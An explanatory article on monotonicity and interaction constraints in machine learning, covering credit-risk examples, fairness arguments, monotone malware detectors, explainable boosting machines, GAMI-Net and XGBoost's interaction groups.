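# Monotonicity and Interaction Constraints in Machine Learning: What They Guarantee and Where They Fail

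## What the two kinds of constraint say

Lenders, insurers and hospitals use machine learning to make predictions, such as a borrower's chance of default, from facts about a person, called features. A learning algorithm finds a rule that connects features to predictions by fitting past cases. Modern algorithms can fit rules of almost any shape, and constraints narrow the choice. A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a prediction can change as a feature increases. For example, it can require that more debt never lowers the predicted risk of default. An interaction constraint limits which features can change one another's effects. For example, it can rule out a model in which debt affects the prediction more for renters than for homeowners.

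Monotonicity constraints are most common in credit. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, describes them as a way to keep the flexibility of modern methods while making models follow economic reasoning that bank supervisors already accept. The Alan Turing Institute's *Monotonicity Constraints* includes examples from other fields, such as a healthcare model in which the predicted cost cannot fall as age or the number of chronic conditions increases.

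### A loan model with a dip

Suppose a lender fits a model to 10,000 past loans. An analyst then takes one applicant and changes only the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments.

| Debt-to-income ratio | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default risk | 4% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 13% | 19% |

According to this model, an applicant at 40% could look safer by borrowing more. The likely cause is too little data. If only thirty past borrowers had ratios near 50%, and four of them defaulted, the observed default rate there is 13%. One more default would have raised it to 17% and removed the dip.

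A straight-line model could not have produced the dip, because it has a single slope for debt, but more flexible models can. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the ratio above 45%?) and gives the same score to every case that reaches the same endpoint, called a leaf. One tree is usually too weak to be useful, according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*. XGBoost, a widely used open-source library for boosted trees, therefore adds up many trees, choosing each new one to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. With enough questions, some leaf may hold those thirty borrowers and few others. A neural network passes weighted sums of the features through layers of simple curves, which also lets its predictions bend wherever that improves the fit.

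More data would remove a dip caused by noise, but not every dip. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) present a toy model that scores résumés by years of experience, and its curve turns down in two places. At the low end, the model has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted noise in the sample. At the high end, it has learned age discrimination from the training scores, and a larger sample of the same scores would not remove that dip.

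### Monotone in a feature

Write the model as f(x, z), where z is the feature of interest and x stands for all the others. Wang and Gupta's definition is that f is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

Reversing the inequality gives the decreasing version. For a smooth model, the condition means that the slope ∂f/∂z is never negative. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) checks this by finding the smallest slope over all inputs and testing whether it is at least zero. A tree's output changes in jumps, so its slope is not useful and only the comparison of two inputs works. Because the inequality is ≥ rather than >, the condition allows flat stretches, and a model that ignored debt would also satisfy it.

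The condition must hold for every x, including combinations of features that no applicant has yet presented. Ten thousand past borrowers cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) treats a risk-scoring model that breaks the condition anywhere as inadmissible, however accurate it is and however well it behaves on average over a test set. Tan calls this a normative commitment. Supervisors ask for models that are sound and explainable, and requiring a direction that holds for every input is one demanding way to meet that request.

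The definition also keeps x the same on both sides, which is what "all else equal" means. An applicant with a ratio of 50% and a spotless record may well get a lower predicted risk than one with 40% and three missed payments, and this doesn't violate the constraint. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) includes a stronger definition, under which any case that is at least as high on the chosen features must receive at least as high a prediction, whatever its other features are. If debt is the only chosen feature, two applicants with equal debt must receive equal predictions, because each is at least as high as the other. The model can then use nothing except debt. The all-else-equal definition avoids this, but it covers only comparisons in which no other feature differs.

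Full monotonicity assigns a direction to every feature, which is rarely sensible because some features, such as the purpose of a loan, have no agreed direction. Partial monotonicity assigns directions to some features and leaves the rest free. Koklev marks a feature +1 if more of it should mean more risk and −1 if more should mean less, and leaves it unconstrained where the evidence is ambiguous. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* uses the same code, with 0 for a free feature. The guarantee for debt then holds at every value of the free features. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) defines monotonicity in terms of joint changes, which the guarantee also covers. If a model is increasing in both debt and missed payments, raising both together cannot lower the prediction, because raising them one at a time gives the same result and neither step can lower it.

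### Interactions and additive models

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows this with two house-price models that differ in one number.

| Location | Small house | Big house, no interaction | Big house, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 150,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
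| Good | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |

In the model without an interaction, the predicted price starts at 150,000. Being big adds 100,000 in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 at either size. These three numbers reproduce all four predictions. In the other model, being big adds 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. Separate amounts for size and location can't reproduce those predictions without a further 100,000 that applies only to big houses in good locations.

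*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines a set of features as interacting if the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the set. In a model with only two features, they interact if f(x₁, x₂) cannot be written as g(x₁) + h(x₂). A model with no interactions is a constant plus one curve per feature, and is called an additive model or a generalized additive model (GAM).

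For smooth models, monotonicity restricts the sign of a first derivative, ∂f/∂z, while forbidding an interaction between two features sets their mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, to zero everywhere. Neither condition implies the other. The second house-price model has an interaction but is monotone in both features, because a bigger house or a better location always raises the price. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulate data from x₁² + x₂ plus noise, with both features running from −1 to 1. That function is additive, so it has no interaction, but it isn't monotone in x₁ because it falls and then rises.

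Noise can also break monotonicity in an additive model that should be monotone. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao fitted a one-feature additive model that recommends coffee shops by distance. Its ratings were sensible between 5 and 20 km, where there were many examples, but it rated shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. So a ban on interactions would not have removed the dip in the loan model. A monotonicity constraint on debt would have removed it, but the model could still have weighted debt five times as heavily for renters as for homeowners.

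In boosted trees, features interact when they appear on the same path from the top of a tree to a leaf, and adding trees together creates no new interactions. XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints* therefore has users list groups of features that may share a path. Giving every feature its own group produces an additive model. However, overlapping groups can let two features interact even when no group contains both. With the groups {0, 1} and {1, 3, 4}, a tree that splits on feature 0 and then on feature 1 may next split on feature 3.

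When the outcome is yes or no, whether two features interact can depend on the scale. Models of this kind usually add up their contributions as log-odds and then convert the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If a borrower's log-odds of default are −3, a probability of 4.7%, and high debt and a missed payment each add 1, then either one alone raises the probability to 11.9%, and both together raise it to 26.9%. The missed payment adds about 7 percentage points without high debt and 15 with it, so a model that is strictly additive in log-odds has an interaction in probabilities. Monotonicity carries over between the two scales because the conversion curve always rises.

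### Looking at a fitted model

Analysts usually show a feature's effect with a partial dependence plot. To draw one for debt, an analyst sets the debt ratio to 10% for everyone in the data, leaves their other features as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on. An individual curve, also called an ICE curve, shows how the prediction for one person changes as the ratio is varied in the same way.

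A partial dependence plot shows an average, so it can hide effects that differ between cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome for about half of them and lowered it just as steeply for the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. Boosted trees learned the pattern, but their partial dependence plot was nearly flat. The curves for individual cases showed it, with some rising and others falling. A milder version appeared in real data on Boston house prices. A random forest (another model made of many trees) gave an almost flat average curve for the age of the housing, but its predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall with age in the others.

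If a model is monotone increasing in debt, no individual curve for debt falls. If debt doesn't interact with any other feature, its individual curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. A rising partial dependence plot doesn't establish either property, because it shows only the average of these curves. If nine borrowers' predicted risks go up by 2 points and a tenth borrower's goes down by 5, the average still rises by 1.3.

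Even a full set of individual curves is evidence of monotonicity, not proof, because the curves are computed only for the people in the data. When features are correlated, varying one at a time also creates what scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* calls absurd data points, such as a borrower with a debt ratio of 60% and no open loans. The formal definition of monotonicity applies to those impossible cases too. Whether a violation there matters probably depends on how sure one is that such a case will never turn up.

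Accuracy in credit is commonly measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). Google's introductory machine learning course explains it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a default model, the positives are the borrowers who defaulted. Because AUC is an average over pairs, it is poor at detecting violations of a required direction. A dip that affects thirty borrowers in ten thousand leaves nearly every pair in the same order.

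### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is built into the model, so no fitted version can break it. Narayan and Zhao's remedy for the coffee-shop curve is a simple example. They describe the curve by its heights at a series of fixed distances, join these points with straight lines, and require the heights to run in order. Whatever the training data contain, the curve cannot turn the wrong way at or between those distances. Boosted-tree software instead restricts the splits and leaf scores it accepts.

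A soft constraint allows violations but penalizes them. During training, the algorithm minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, typically a weight times the average size of any slope in the wrong direction over a set of sampled points. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) explains that this penalty drops to zero as soon as the sampled points comply. It then stops influencing the model, and later training steps can bring violations back.

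They fitted small neural networks to 100 noisy observations of a curve that mostly rises but has a slightly falling terrace in the middle. They compared networks with no constraint, a penalty on negative slopes at 200 points, and a hard constraint, and checked each for negative slopes at 10,000 points in 100 runs. Without a constraint, every run had violations, and the slope was negative at about 24% of the checked points. The penalty cut this to 0.6% and reduced the average worst negative slope from 1.2 to about 0.0003, but only 2 runs had no violations. The networks with a hard constraint had none in all 100 runs and fitted the observations slightly better than the penalized ones. The violations left by the penalty hardly matter to a forecaster who wants sensible curves, but a bank that has told its supervisor there are none has made a false statement. Tan adds that such violations vary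 with the input and are difficult to audit.

Soft methods can do better than this. Wiedemann and colleagues' method trains a second network that always complies with the constraint and serves as a target for the first. It too had no violations in any of the 100 runs, though its error was somewhat larger. But that result was measured on a grid of points in a problem with one feature, whereas the hard constraint guarantees compliance by construction. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) lists two further strategies, repairing a model after training and relabeling the training cases to respect the required direction. A thorough repair can guarantee compliance, but it has to be repeated each time the model is retrained. Relabeling makes the training data consistent with the constraint but does not constrain a flexible model between the data points.

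A hard constraint guarantees only that the model obeys the chosen direction. XGBoost's demonstration uses simulated data in which the true response rises overall but also oscillates. The unconstrained trees recovered the oscillation, while the constrained trees kept the upward trend but lost the oscillation.

People disagree about how to use these tools. Some think that experts in the field should decide the direction of each feature's effect in advance and build it into the model. Others give priority to limiting interactions, because a person can look at a sum of separate curves and see where one turns the wrong way. A third group prefers to fit the model freely, inspect what it has learned, and correct it where it is wrong. The dispute comes down to five questions: whether the available methods enforce a direction for every input, how much the constraints reduce accuracy, where the directions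 come from and whether to trust them or the data when the two conflict, what is still undecided once each feature has a direction, and whether auditors find constrained models easier to check.

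## The case for fixing directions in advance

Most people accept some rules about decisions without looking at any data. Parking illegally for longer shouldn't bring a smaller fine, and a babysitter who works more hours shouldn't earn less. Wang and Gupta collected such examples in a 2020 paper that became a founding statement of the ethical case for monotonicity constraints. Most of these examples follow one of two principles. A model should never penalize a good attribute, such as a better repayment record, and it should favor the less fortunate when two people are otherwise equal. Each principle fixes the direction of a feature's effect, so a developer can build it into any model whose score decides who gets a benefit.

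A model can break such rules where data are thin, as the dip in the loan model showed. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* explains why this is especially likely with features that record failures, such as missed payments or convictions. Few people have many of either, so data are scarce at the high end. The true effect also tends to flatten there, because a sixth missed payment adds less risk than a first, and a little noise is then enough to make the fitted curve slope the wrong way. People with unusual records are therefore the most likely to be affected by a dip.

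A hard constraint also holds for new applicants because, as Wang and Gupta point out, its effect doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. A fairness statistic measured on last year's applicants may not hold for next year's.

Narayan and Zhao note that fixing directions in advance also lets a developer tell users, before training, what the model will never do. Checking a neural network after training can be very hard. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete. That makes it about as hard as proving that a large logical formula has no solution, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Building the direction in replaces this check with a simple condition on the model's structure.

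### Law students, cardholders and schools

Wang and Gupta tested their proposal on three public data sets. The best known covers 27,234 law students. They used each student's undergraduate grade average and score on the law school admission test (LSAT) to predict whether the student would pass the bar exam. They then asked what would happen if a school used the prediction to award places or scholarships.

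A neural network trained on data from 19,064 of these students broke the rule against penalizing good attributes. Among students with an LSAT score of 15 (on the scale used at the time), it rated those with a grade average of 2.7 above those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated those with an LSAT score of 10 above those with 15. Boosted trees also broke the rule, and an additive model without constraints penalized some higher grade averages.

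Even with nineteen thousand examples and only two features, few students had such combinations of grades and scores. Wang and Gupta add that accurate records could produce the same pattern. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, its best students would have that grade too. The model might then learn to rank a 2.7 above a 3.5, and collecting more records from the same schools would not help.

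The credit experiment used data on 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan to predict who would default. One feature was the number of months a customer was behind on payments. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind, and their default rates varied erratically. An additive model with two features, marital status and repayment status in April, fit this noise and predicted a lower risk for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. A monotonicity constraint on repayment status removed this reversal. A larger version used 24 features and constrained the six that recorded repayment in each month from April to September.

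The third data set illustrates the principle of favoring the less fortunate. It contains 619,327 requests that teachers posted on DonorsChoose.org, asking the public to fund classroom projects. The site labeled 5.91% of them "exciting", partly based on whether they were fully funded. A model that predicts this label could rank requests for donors. Without constraints, a two-feature model gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools one level less poor, regardless of how many students the project served. It also scored projects reaching 30 to 100 students higher than larger ones. Constraints on poverty and on the number of students removed both patterns.

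The table gives test results for the additive models in all three experiments.

| Data | Features | Features constrained | Measure | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
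| School funding | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Some of these comparisons are weak evidence that the constraints don't make predictions worse. In the law school data, 94.86% of students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been about as accurate as any of the fitted ones. With or without constraints, the two-feature funding model was barely better than guessing. The 28-feature funding model provides stronger evidence because it had real predictive power, and the constraints didn't reduce it.

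The exception is the fall from 82.02% to 80.86% in the larger credit model. Accuracy on the training data barely changed, from 82.44% to 82.35%, so Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to the randomness of the sample. They may be right, but one split of the data can't settle it, and repeating the experiment on several random splits would have helped. The test set held 6,000 customers, so the constrained model made about 70 more mistakes. If both models were tested on the same customers, chance in the test sample would rarely produce a gap that large unless the models disagreed on roughly a fifth of them. The results also date from 2020 and cover only one simple kind of model. Koklev's newer benchmark on credit data distinguishes conditions where constraints cause no loss from conditions where lenders should expect a measurable one.

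Supporters can reply that accuracy on test data resembling the training set does not measure the benefits of constraints. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) lists extrapolation, auditability and regulatory defensibility among these benefits. Accuracy, like AUC, is also an average, so it barely changes when a model penalizes a few applicants for good records, whereas a rule against such penalties applies to every applicant.

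### Rules for individuals and goals for groups

Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological, a term from ethics for judging actions by whether they follow a rule. They describe most work on fairness in machine learning as consequentialist because it compares outcomes across groups, such as a model's acceptance rates for men and women.

They illustrate the difference with a national agency that must fund poorer schools more often than richer ones on average. The agency could meet that goal while favoring richer schools in some states, if the other states made up for it. But if a model uses only a school's state and its poverty level, and a constraint prevents greater poverty from lowering the score, poorer schools do at least as well as richer ones in every state.

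The individual rule can also help with the group goal. In the 28-feature funding experiment, the constraint reduced the largest gap in selection rates favoring a less poor group from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. However, Wang and Gupta prove that a constraint can limit such gaps but not rule them out.

Pursuing group fairness without constraining how a model treats individuals can leave individuals worse off. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) describes two grievances a rejected applicant might have. The applicant can feel class resentment if the same record would have done better in another demographic group, and score resentment if a worse record would have done better. A model avoids both if it never uses group membership and is monotone in every feature that has a better and a worse direction.

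Cole and Williamson's simulated example shows how score resentment can arise even when data is plentiful. Applicants had a single test score, and later performance closely tracked it. Scores were more spread out in the majority group, so a model that accepted everyone above a cutoff gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance rates cut the ratio to 1.13, but the model did this by favoring applicants who scored about 0.9. Everyone between 0.9 and 4.0 had a lower chance of acceptance than they did, so an applicant with a 3 could have gained by answering questions wrongly.

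Adding a monotonicity constraint removed the dip and gave a ratio of 1.11. The constrained model instead reached near-equality by lowering the score at which acceptance became possible and making acceptance less certain for the top scorers. In this example, imposing the individual rule did not compromise the group goal.

They repeated the comparison with neural networks on real data about law students, people arrested in Florida and German loan applicants. For a given gap between groups, the monotone networks were about as accurate as the unconstrained ones or slightly less so. The problem from the simulation also appeared in the law school data. Women in the sample tended to have higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men, so an unconstrained network under strong pressure to equalize outcomes often rewarded a lower LSAT score. This problem is a stronger argument for constraints than overfitting,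 because the training objective produced the perverse rule and more data would not have removed it.

### Learning from few examples

An older argument for fixing directions is statistical rather than ethical. If a direction is true, imposing it rules out many wrong models, so there is less to learn from the data. For example, two features with five levels each have 25 combinations of levels, which allow about 33.6 million possible yes-or-no rules, but only 252 of those rules are increasing in both features. A learner with a few dozen examples is much more likely to find a good rule in the smaller set.

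Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) tested this idea on Bayesian networks in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, which dates from 2005. These networks combine a diagram of which variables influence which with a table of probabilities for each variable. A direction becomes a set of inequalities between entries in a table, for example that a heavier car is never more likely to have good fuel economy. The researchers chose the directions from common knowledge and earlier publications, without examining the data.

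Altendorf and colleagues compared networks with and without fixed directions on five data sets, which covered fuel economy, diabetes, breast tumors, survival after breast cancer surgery and the acceptability of cars. They used training sets of between 1 and 50 examples and drew 50 random samples of each size. The constrained networks did as well or better at nearly every size. They report the clearest improvement with fewer than ten examples, but they also note frequent ties at small sizes, so the benefit was probably modest.

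For the cancer surgery data, the researchers had assumed that older patients would be less likely to survive, but the records showed high survival among both younger and older patients. Simpler methods, including one that ignored the features and always guessed the more common outcome, beat their networks at every training set size up to 50. They concluded that their assumptions about both the network's structure and the directions had been wrong. The small-data argument therefore depends on the assumed direction being correct, and a small data set gives an expert little chance to discover a mistake.

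Recent work gives this argument limited support. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists sparse or noisy training data among the usual reasons for imposing monotonicity. In experiments with a new type of model, *The Spectral Neuron* (2026) found that building in the direction made complicated monotone functions slightly easier to learn from little data, but the advantage disappeared as data grew. A bank with a million loans may still benefit, because large data sets also have regions with few examples. The Taiwanese lender's data on 30,000 customers included only 122 training examples with the worst payment records.

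### When someone is looking for the exception

Malware detection is another reason to want a guarantee for every input. Many detectors compute a maliciousness score from features such as the functions a program uses, and some features lower that score. An attacker can add harmless content until it outweighs the signs of malice. This tactic fails if adding content can never lower the score. The defender doesn't need to predict what the attacker will add or have similar examples in the training data.

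Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone malware detector from boosted trees. They kept only features that attackers can easily change in at most one direction, and made the score monotone in all of them. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the detector caught 61.9% of malicious programs, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. They call this difference the cost of security. Part of it must come from discarding features rather than from the constraint, since the monotone detector used only about half of the original 200,000.

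Using the two detectors together avoids much of that loss. Incer and colleagues flagged a program whenever either detector did, and caught about 73% at a similar false alarm rate. Attackers could still hide some of those programs from the ordinary detector, but adding content could not hide the 56% that the monotone one caught. Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its antivirus service in late 2018. In 2019 it reported that its monotone models detected less malware overall but caught attacks that the others missed, and that one of them was blocking malware on about 200,000 devices a month.

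The guarantee requires more than a monotone model. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that it holds if the attacker's changes can only raise the features. With a standard feature set that lacks this property, monotone boosted trees withstood attacks on 73.5% of the samples, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. With 40 features chosen to be hard to lower, the monotone trees withstood every attack, but their AUC was only 0.762, compared with 0.923 for ordinary trees that withstood 99.0%. Many defenders would prefer the ordinary trees on those figures, but the 99.0% was measured on eight known attacks, whereas the proof also covers attacks of the same kind that nobody has yet devised.

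That trade-off has since become much less severe. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a detector for Android apps that matched the best existing detectors when nobody was attacking. None of five families of attack evaded it, including attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. For each internal signal, the detector keeps the highest value that any item in the app produces, so extra items can raise a signal but can't lower it. The final score is monotone in those signals. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise content.

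### What the supporters concede

Wang and Gupta call monotonicity constraints necessary and useful but "certainly not sufficient or applicable to all situations". Their method does not directly apply to inputs without a natural order, such as addresses, photographs and voice recordings. They also accept that a constraint may lower test accuracy when the training and test data share a bias, because a model that reproduces the bias scores better.

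The most demanding condition is that developers must identify and constrain every relevant feature. Suppose a lender constrains the number of months overdue but not the total of late fees, and the model learns from a few odd cases that high fees go with low risk. When a customer starts paying on time, both features fall, and the predicted risk can rise even though the model still satisfies the constraint on months overdue. Features that look harmless can also stand in for sensitive ones and cause indirect discrimination. Tan values the constraint in credit scoring because it protects borrowers who reduce their debts and keeps the reasons for a refusal coherent, but warns that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee". A score can move in the right direction for every borrower and still be less accurate for one group than for another.

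## The case for limiting which features may interact

The late-fee problem arises because the lender didn't think of constraining late fees. If the model were a sum of one curve per feature, an analyst reviewing the curves would see the late-fee curve slope the wrong way, even if nobody had anticipated the mistake. The main argument for limiting interactions is that a person can then check the whole model, including the parts that seemed harmless beforehand. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found this way that a model of pneumonia risk had learned to associate asthma with lower risk.

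An additive model with twenty features consists of twenty charts and a constant. An applicant's score is the constant plus one reading from each chart, so a loan officer can see which features lowered it. The number of charts grows quickly once features interact, because any set of features can have an effect of its own. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model with p features can have 2^p − 1 separate effects, which is more than a million for twenty features. Allowing only single features and pairs limits the number to 210.

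### Adding pairs to an additive model

Some effects really do depend on each other, and a purely additive model can't represent them. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding selected two-feature terms:

g(E[y]) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, and g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up, such as log-odds. Each fᵢ is a curve, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that can be plotted as a heat map. Later papers often call such models GAMI, for generalized additive models with interactions.

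Choosing the pairs is the hard part. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and fitting a surface for each would be slow and risk overfitting. Lou and colleagues first fit the one-feature curves and compute the remaining errors. Their screening method, called FAST, then looks for patterns in those errors. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range in two, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts each case's error as the average for its quadrant. It tries all possible cuts and records how much error remains after the best ones. The pairs with the least remaining error get a surface.

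The house prices with an interaction show what FAST looks for. If all four kinds of house are equally common, adding the best separate amounts for size and location gives predicted prices that are each off by 25,000. The predictions are too low for small houses in bad locations and big houses in good ones, and too high for the other two kinds. Using the average price in each of the four quadrants instead removes these errors.

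FAST is quick but crude. On 10,000 simulated cases with 11 interacting pairs, it ranked ten of them above all other pairs and took about ten seconds, while the most accurate rival method took almost a week. In a harder simulation with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

Lou and colleagues compared additive models with and without feature pairs on ten data sets, using random forests as the benchmark for accuracy. On the five yes-or-no problems, pairs reduced the additive model's error rate by 19% on average, and random forests reduced it by 21%. On the five problems with numerical outcomes, the average reductions in error were 16% and 17%. Results on some data sets differed greatly from these averages. In a letter-recognition task, pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%, but a random forest reduced it to 6.2%, probably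 because larger combinations of features mattered.

These results support the accuracy of pairwise models more than their readability. Lou and colleagues included every pair in the smaller problems and up to 1,000 pairs in the others. Each pair has its own heat map, and 1,000 are too many for anyone to study. They suggest ranking the terms by how much each one varies across cases and looking at the largest. That is sensible, but it leaves part of the model unread, and a pairwise term that matters a great deal to thirty unusual borrowers may rank near the bottom.

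Some credit models need far fewer surfaces. Yang and colleagues (2024) fitted boosted trees of varying depth to 18 payment features from the Taiwanese cardholder data. Trees with one split per path use only one feature each, which makes the model additive, while a second split allows interactions between pairs of features but nothing larger. AUC was 0.772 for the additive model, 0.774 with pairs and 0.776 with three-way interactions, and deeper trees brought no further gain. Removing the effects that barely helped from a version with pairs and monotonicity constraints cut the number of surfaces from 97 to 24 and left AUC at about 0.772.

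For bicycle rentals, by contrast, the typical error, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.662 without interactions to 0.413 with pairs, presumably because busy hours differ between working days and weekends. Trees with five splits per path reduced it only a little more, to 0.395. So a ban on all interactions can raise the error hardly at all or a great deal, depending on the problem, while a limit of two features at a time raised it fairly little in both of these cases.

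### Explainable boosting machines and GAMI-Net

The best-known implementation of Lou and colleagues' idea is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft researchers distribute as open-source software. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) describe its two stages in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*. In the first stage, the program cycles through the features many times. At each feature, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors, splitting only on that feature, and adds the tree to the model. The debt curve is the sum of all the trees for debt, so it rises and falls in steps. In the second stage, the program keeps the curves fixed, uses FAST to pick pairs of features, and fits more trees to the remaining errors, each using one of those pairs.

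*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) replaces trees with small neural networks, fitting each curve with a one-input network and each surface with a two-input network. The program keeps the smallest set of curves and surfaces whose error on held-out data is within 1% of the best. It can add a surface only if at least one of the two features also has a curve. It also penalizes overlap between a curve and a surface, measured as the average product of their values over the data. Without such a penalty, part of the effect of debt could appear in either the debt curve or one of the surfaces that include debt, so the same predictions could produce different charts. At the end of training, the program adjusts all the remaining curves and surfaces together, which an EBM does not do.

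The pruning made a large difference in a simulation with 100 features, of which only six affected the outcome. With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net kept exactly those six curves and the two surfaces that belonged in the model. An EBM keeps every curve, so it had all 100, along with 20 surfaces, and the irrelevant curves and surfaces accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in its predictions. On data about a bank's marketing calls, GAMI-Net kept 11 curves and 8 surfaces. Its curve for age was smooth, while the EBM's swung up and down past age 80. A smooth curve is easier to explain, but smoothness alone isn't evidence that it is right. On 20 other data sets, neither method was consistently more accurate.

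### Interaction constraints in boosted trees

A lender that already uses ordinary boosted trees can restrict them instead of changing methods. In XGBoost, the lender lists the groups of features that may appear on the same path through a tree. Suppose the groups are {debt, income} and {missed payments, age, loan purpose}. The first split in a tree may use any of these features. If it uses debt, every later split in that tree must use debt or income, because no group joins debt to anything else. The next tree can again start with any feature, such as missed payments.

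Debt and missed payments can then both affect the prediction, but they never appear in the same tree. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2020) explain in *Feature Interactions in XGBoost* why this prevents an interaction. Debt affects the prediction only through the trees that contain it, and a change in missed payments does not change the output of those trees. If income stays the same, raising the debt ratio from 30% to 40% therefore adds the same amount to the score whatever the payment record is.

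XGBoost's tutorial describes overlapping groups incorrectly. In its example, mentioned earlier, a tree with the groups {0, 1} and {1, 3, 4} may split on feature 3 after features 0 and 1. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, read the source code and ran experiments for *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*. They found that all the features on a path must belong to a single group, so after splitting on features 0 and 1, the tree can only split on 0 or 1 again. Two features therefore cannot interact unless some group contains both.

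The same rule appears in a thread on XGBoost's user forum, *Feature Interaction Constraint Overlap*, in which GCBallesteros asked whether overlapping groups would merge into one. A user called hcho3 answered that the program accepts a split only if a single group contains every feature on the path, including the new one. But the error in the documentation for version 1.1.0 was still in XGBoost's online tutorial in June 2026.

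The actual rule is stricter than the one in the tutorial. A bank that trusts the tutorial may avoid overlapping groups unnecessarily, but it won't end up with hidden interactions. With the groups {0, 1} and {1, 3}, a tree can split on feature 1 and then use feature 0 on one branch and feature 3 on the other. Features 0 and 3 still don't interact, because the tree is the sum of a term in features 0 and 1 and a term in features 1 and 3. The same rule allows deeper trees in a model limited to pairwise interactions. Yang and colleagues (2024) note that a user can list every pair as a group, so that a path that has split on debt and income can keep splitting only on those two.

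Interaction and monotonicity constraints also work together. XGBoost's demonstration script *interaction constraints* lets the first feature interact only with the second and requires that predictions never rise as the first feature increases. The script then checks the fitted trees against the allowed interaction groups, increases the first feature through all its observed values, and checks whether any prediction rises.

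Modelers still have to choose the groups, and XGBoost's tutorial suggests using expert knowledge or an algorithm that ranks interactions. It adds that regulation may be a reason to exclude an interaction even if it improves predictions. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (Vodret, Pacini and Bongiorno, 2025) uses groups to find which combinations of data points help its models predict whether a sequence of market data is running forwards or backwards.

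Goyal and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find useful feature groups from the data, beginning with random groups. In 20 attempts, four sets of groups beat the unconstrained model on one data set and three on another. The largest gain, from 84.6% to 87.9% accuracy, is weak evidence. The percentages match a test set of 91 cases, so the better model got only three more cases right, and it was the best of many random tries.

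The algorithm builds each group one feature at a time, starting with the feature that predicts best alone. It adds another feature if a simple regression predicts better with products of the features than without them. When no addition helps, it starts a new group. The resulting constraints clearly improved predictions on three of seven data sets with numerical outcomes, but they reduced accuracy on most of the nine classification data sets. This is discouraging for lenders, since predicting default is a classification problem.

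Goyal and colleagues usually got better results on the numerical problems when they constrained only the first few trees and worked out new groups for each of those trees from the remaining errors. XGBoost doesn't do this by itself. It applies the same groups to every tree, according to *Feature Interaction on residuals*, another forum thread. Readability and expert knowledge are better reasons to constrain interactions than automatic grouping, which is not yet a good one.

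### Splitting a model into curves and surfaces

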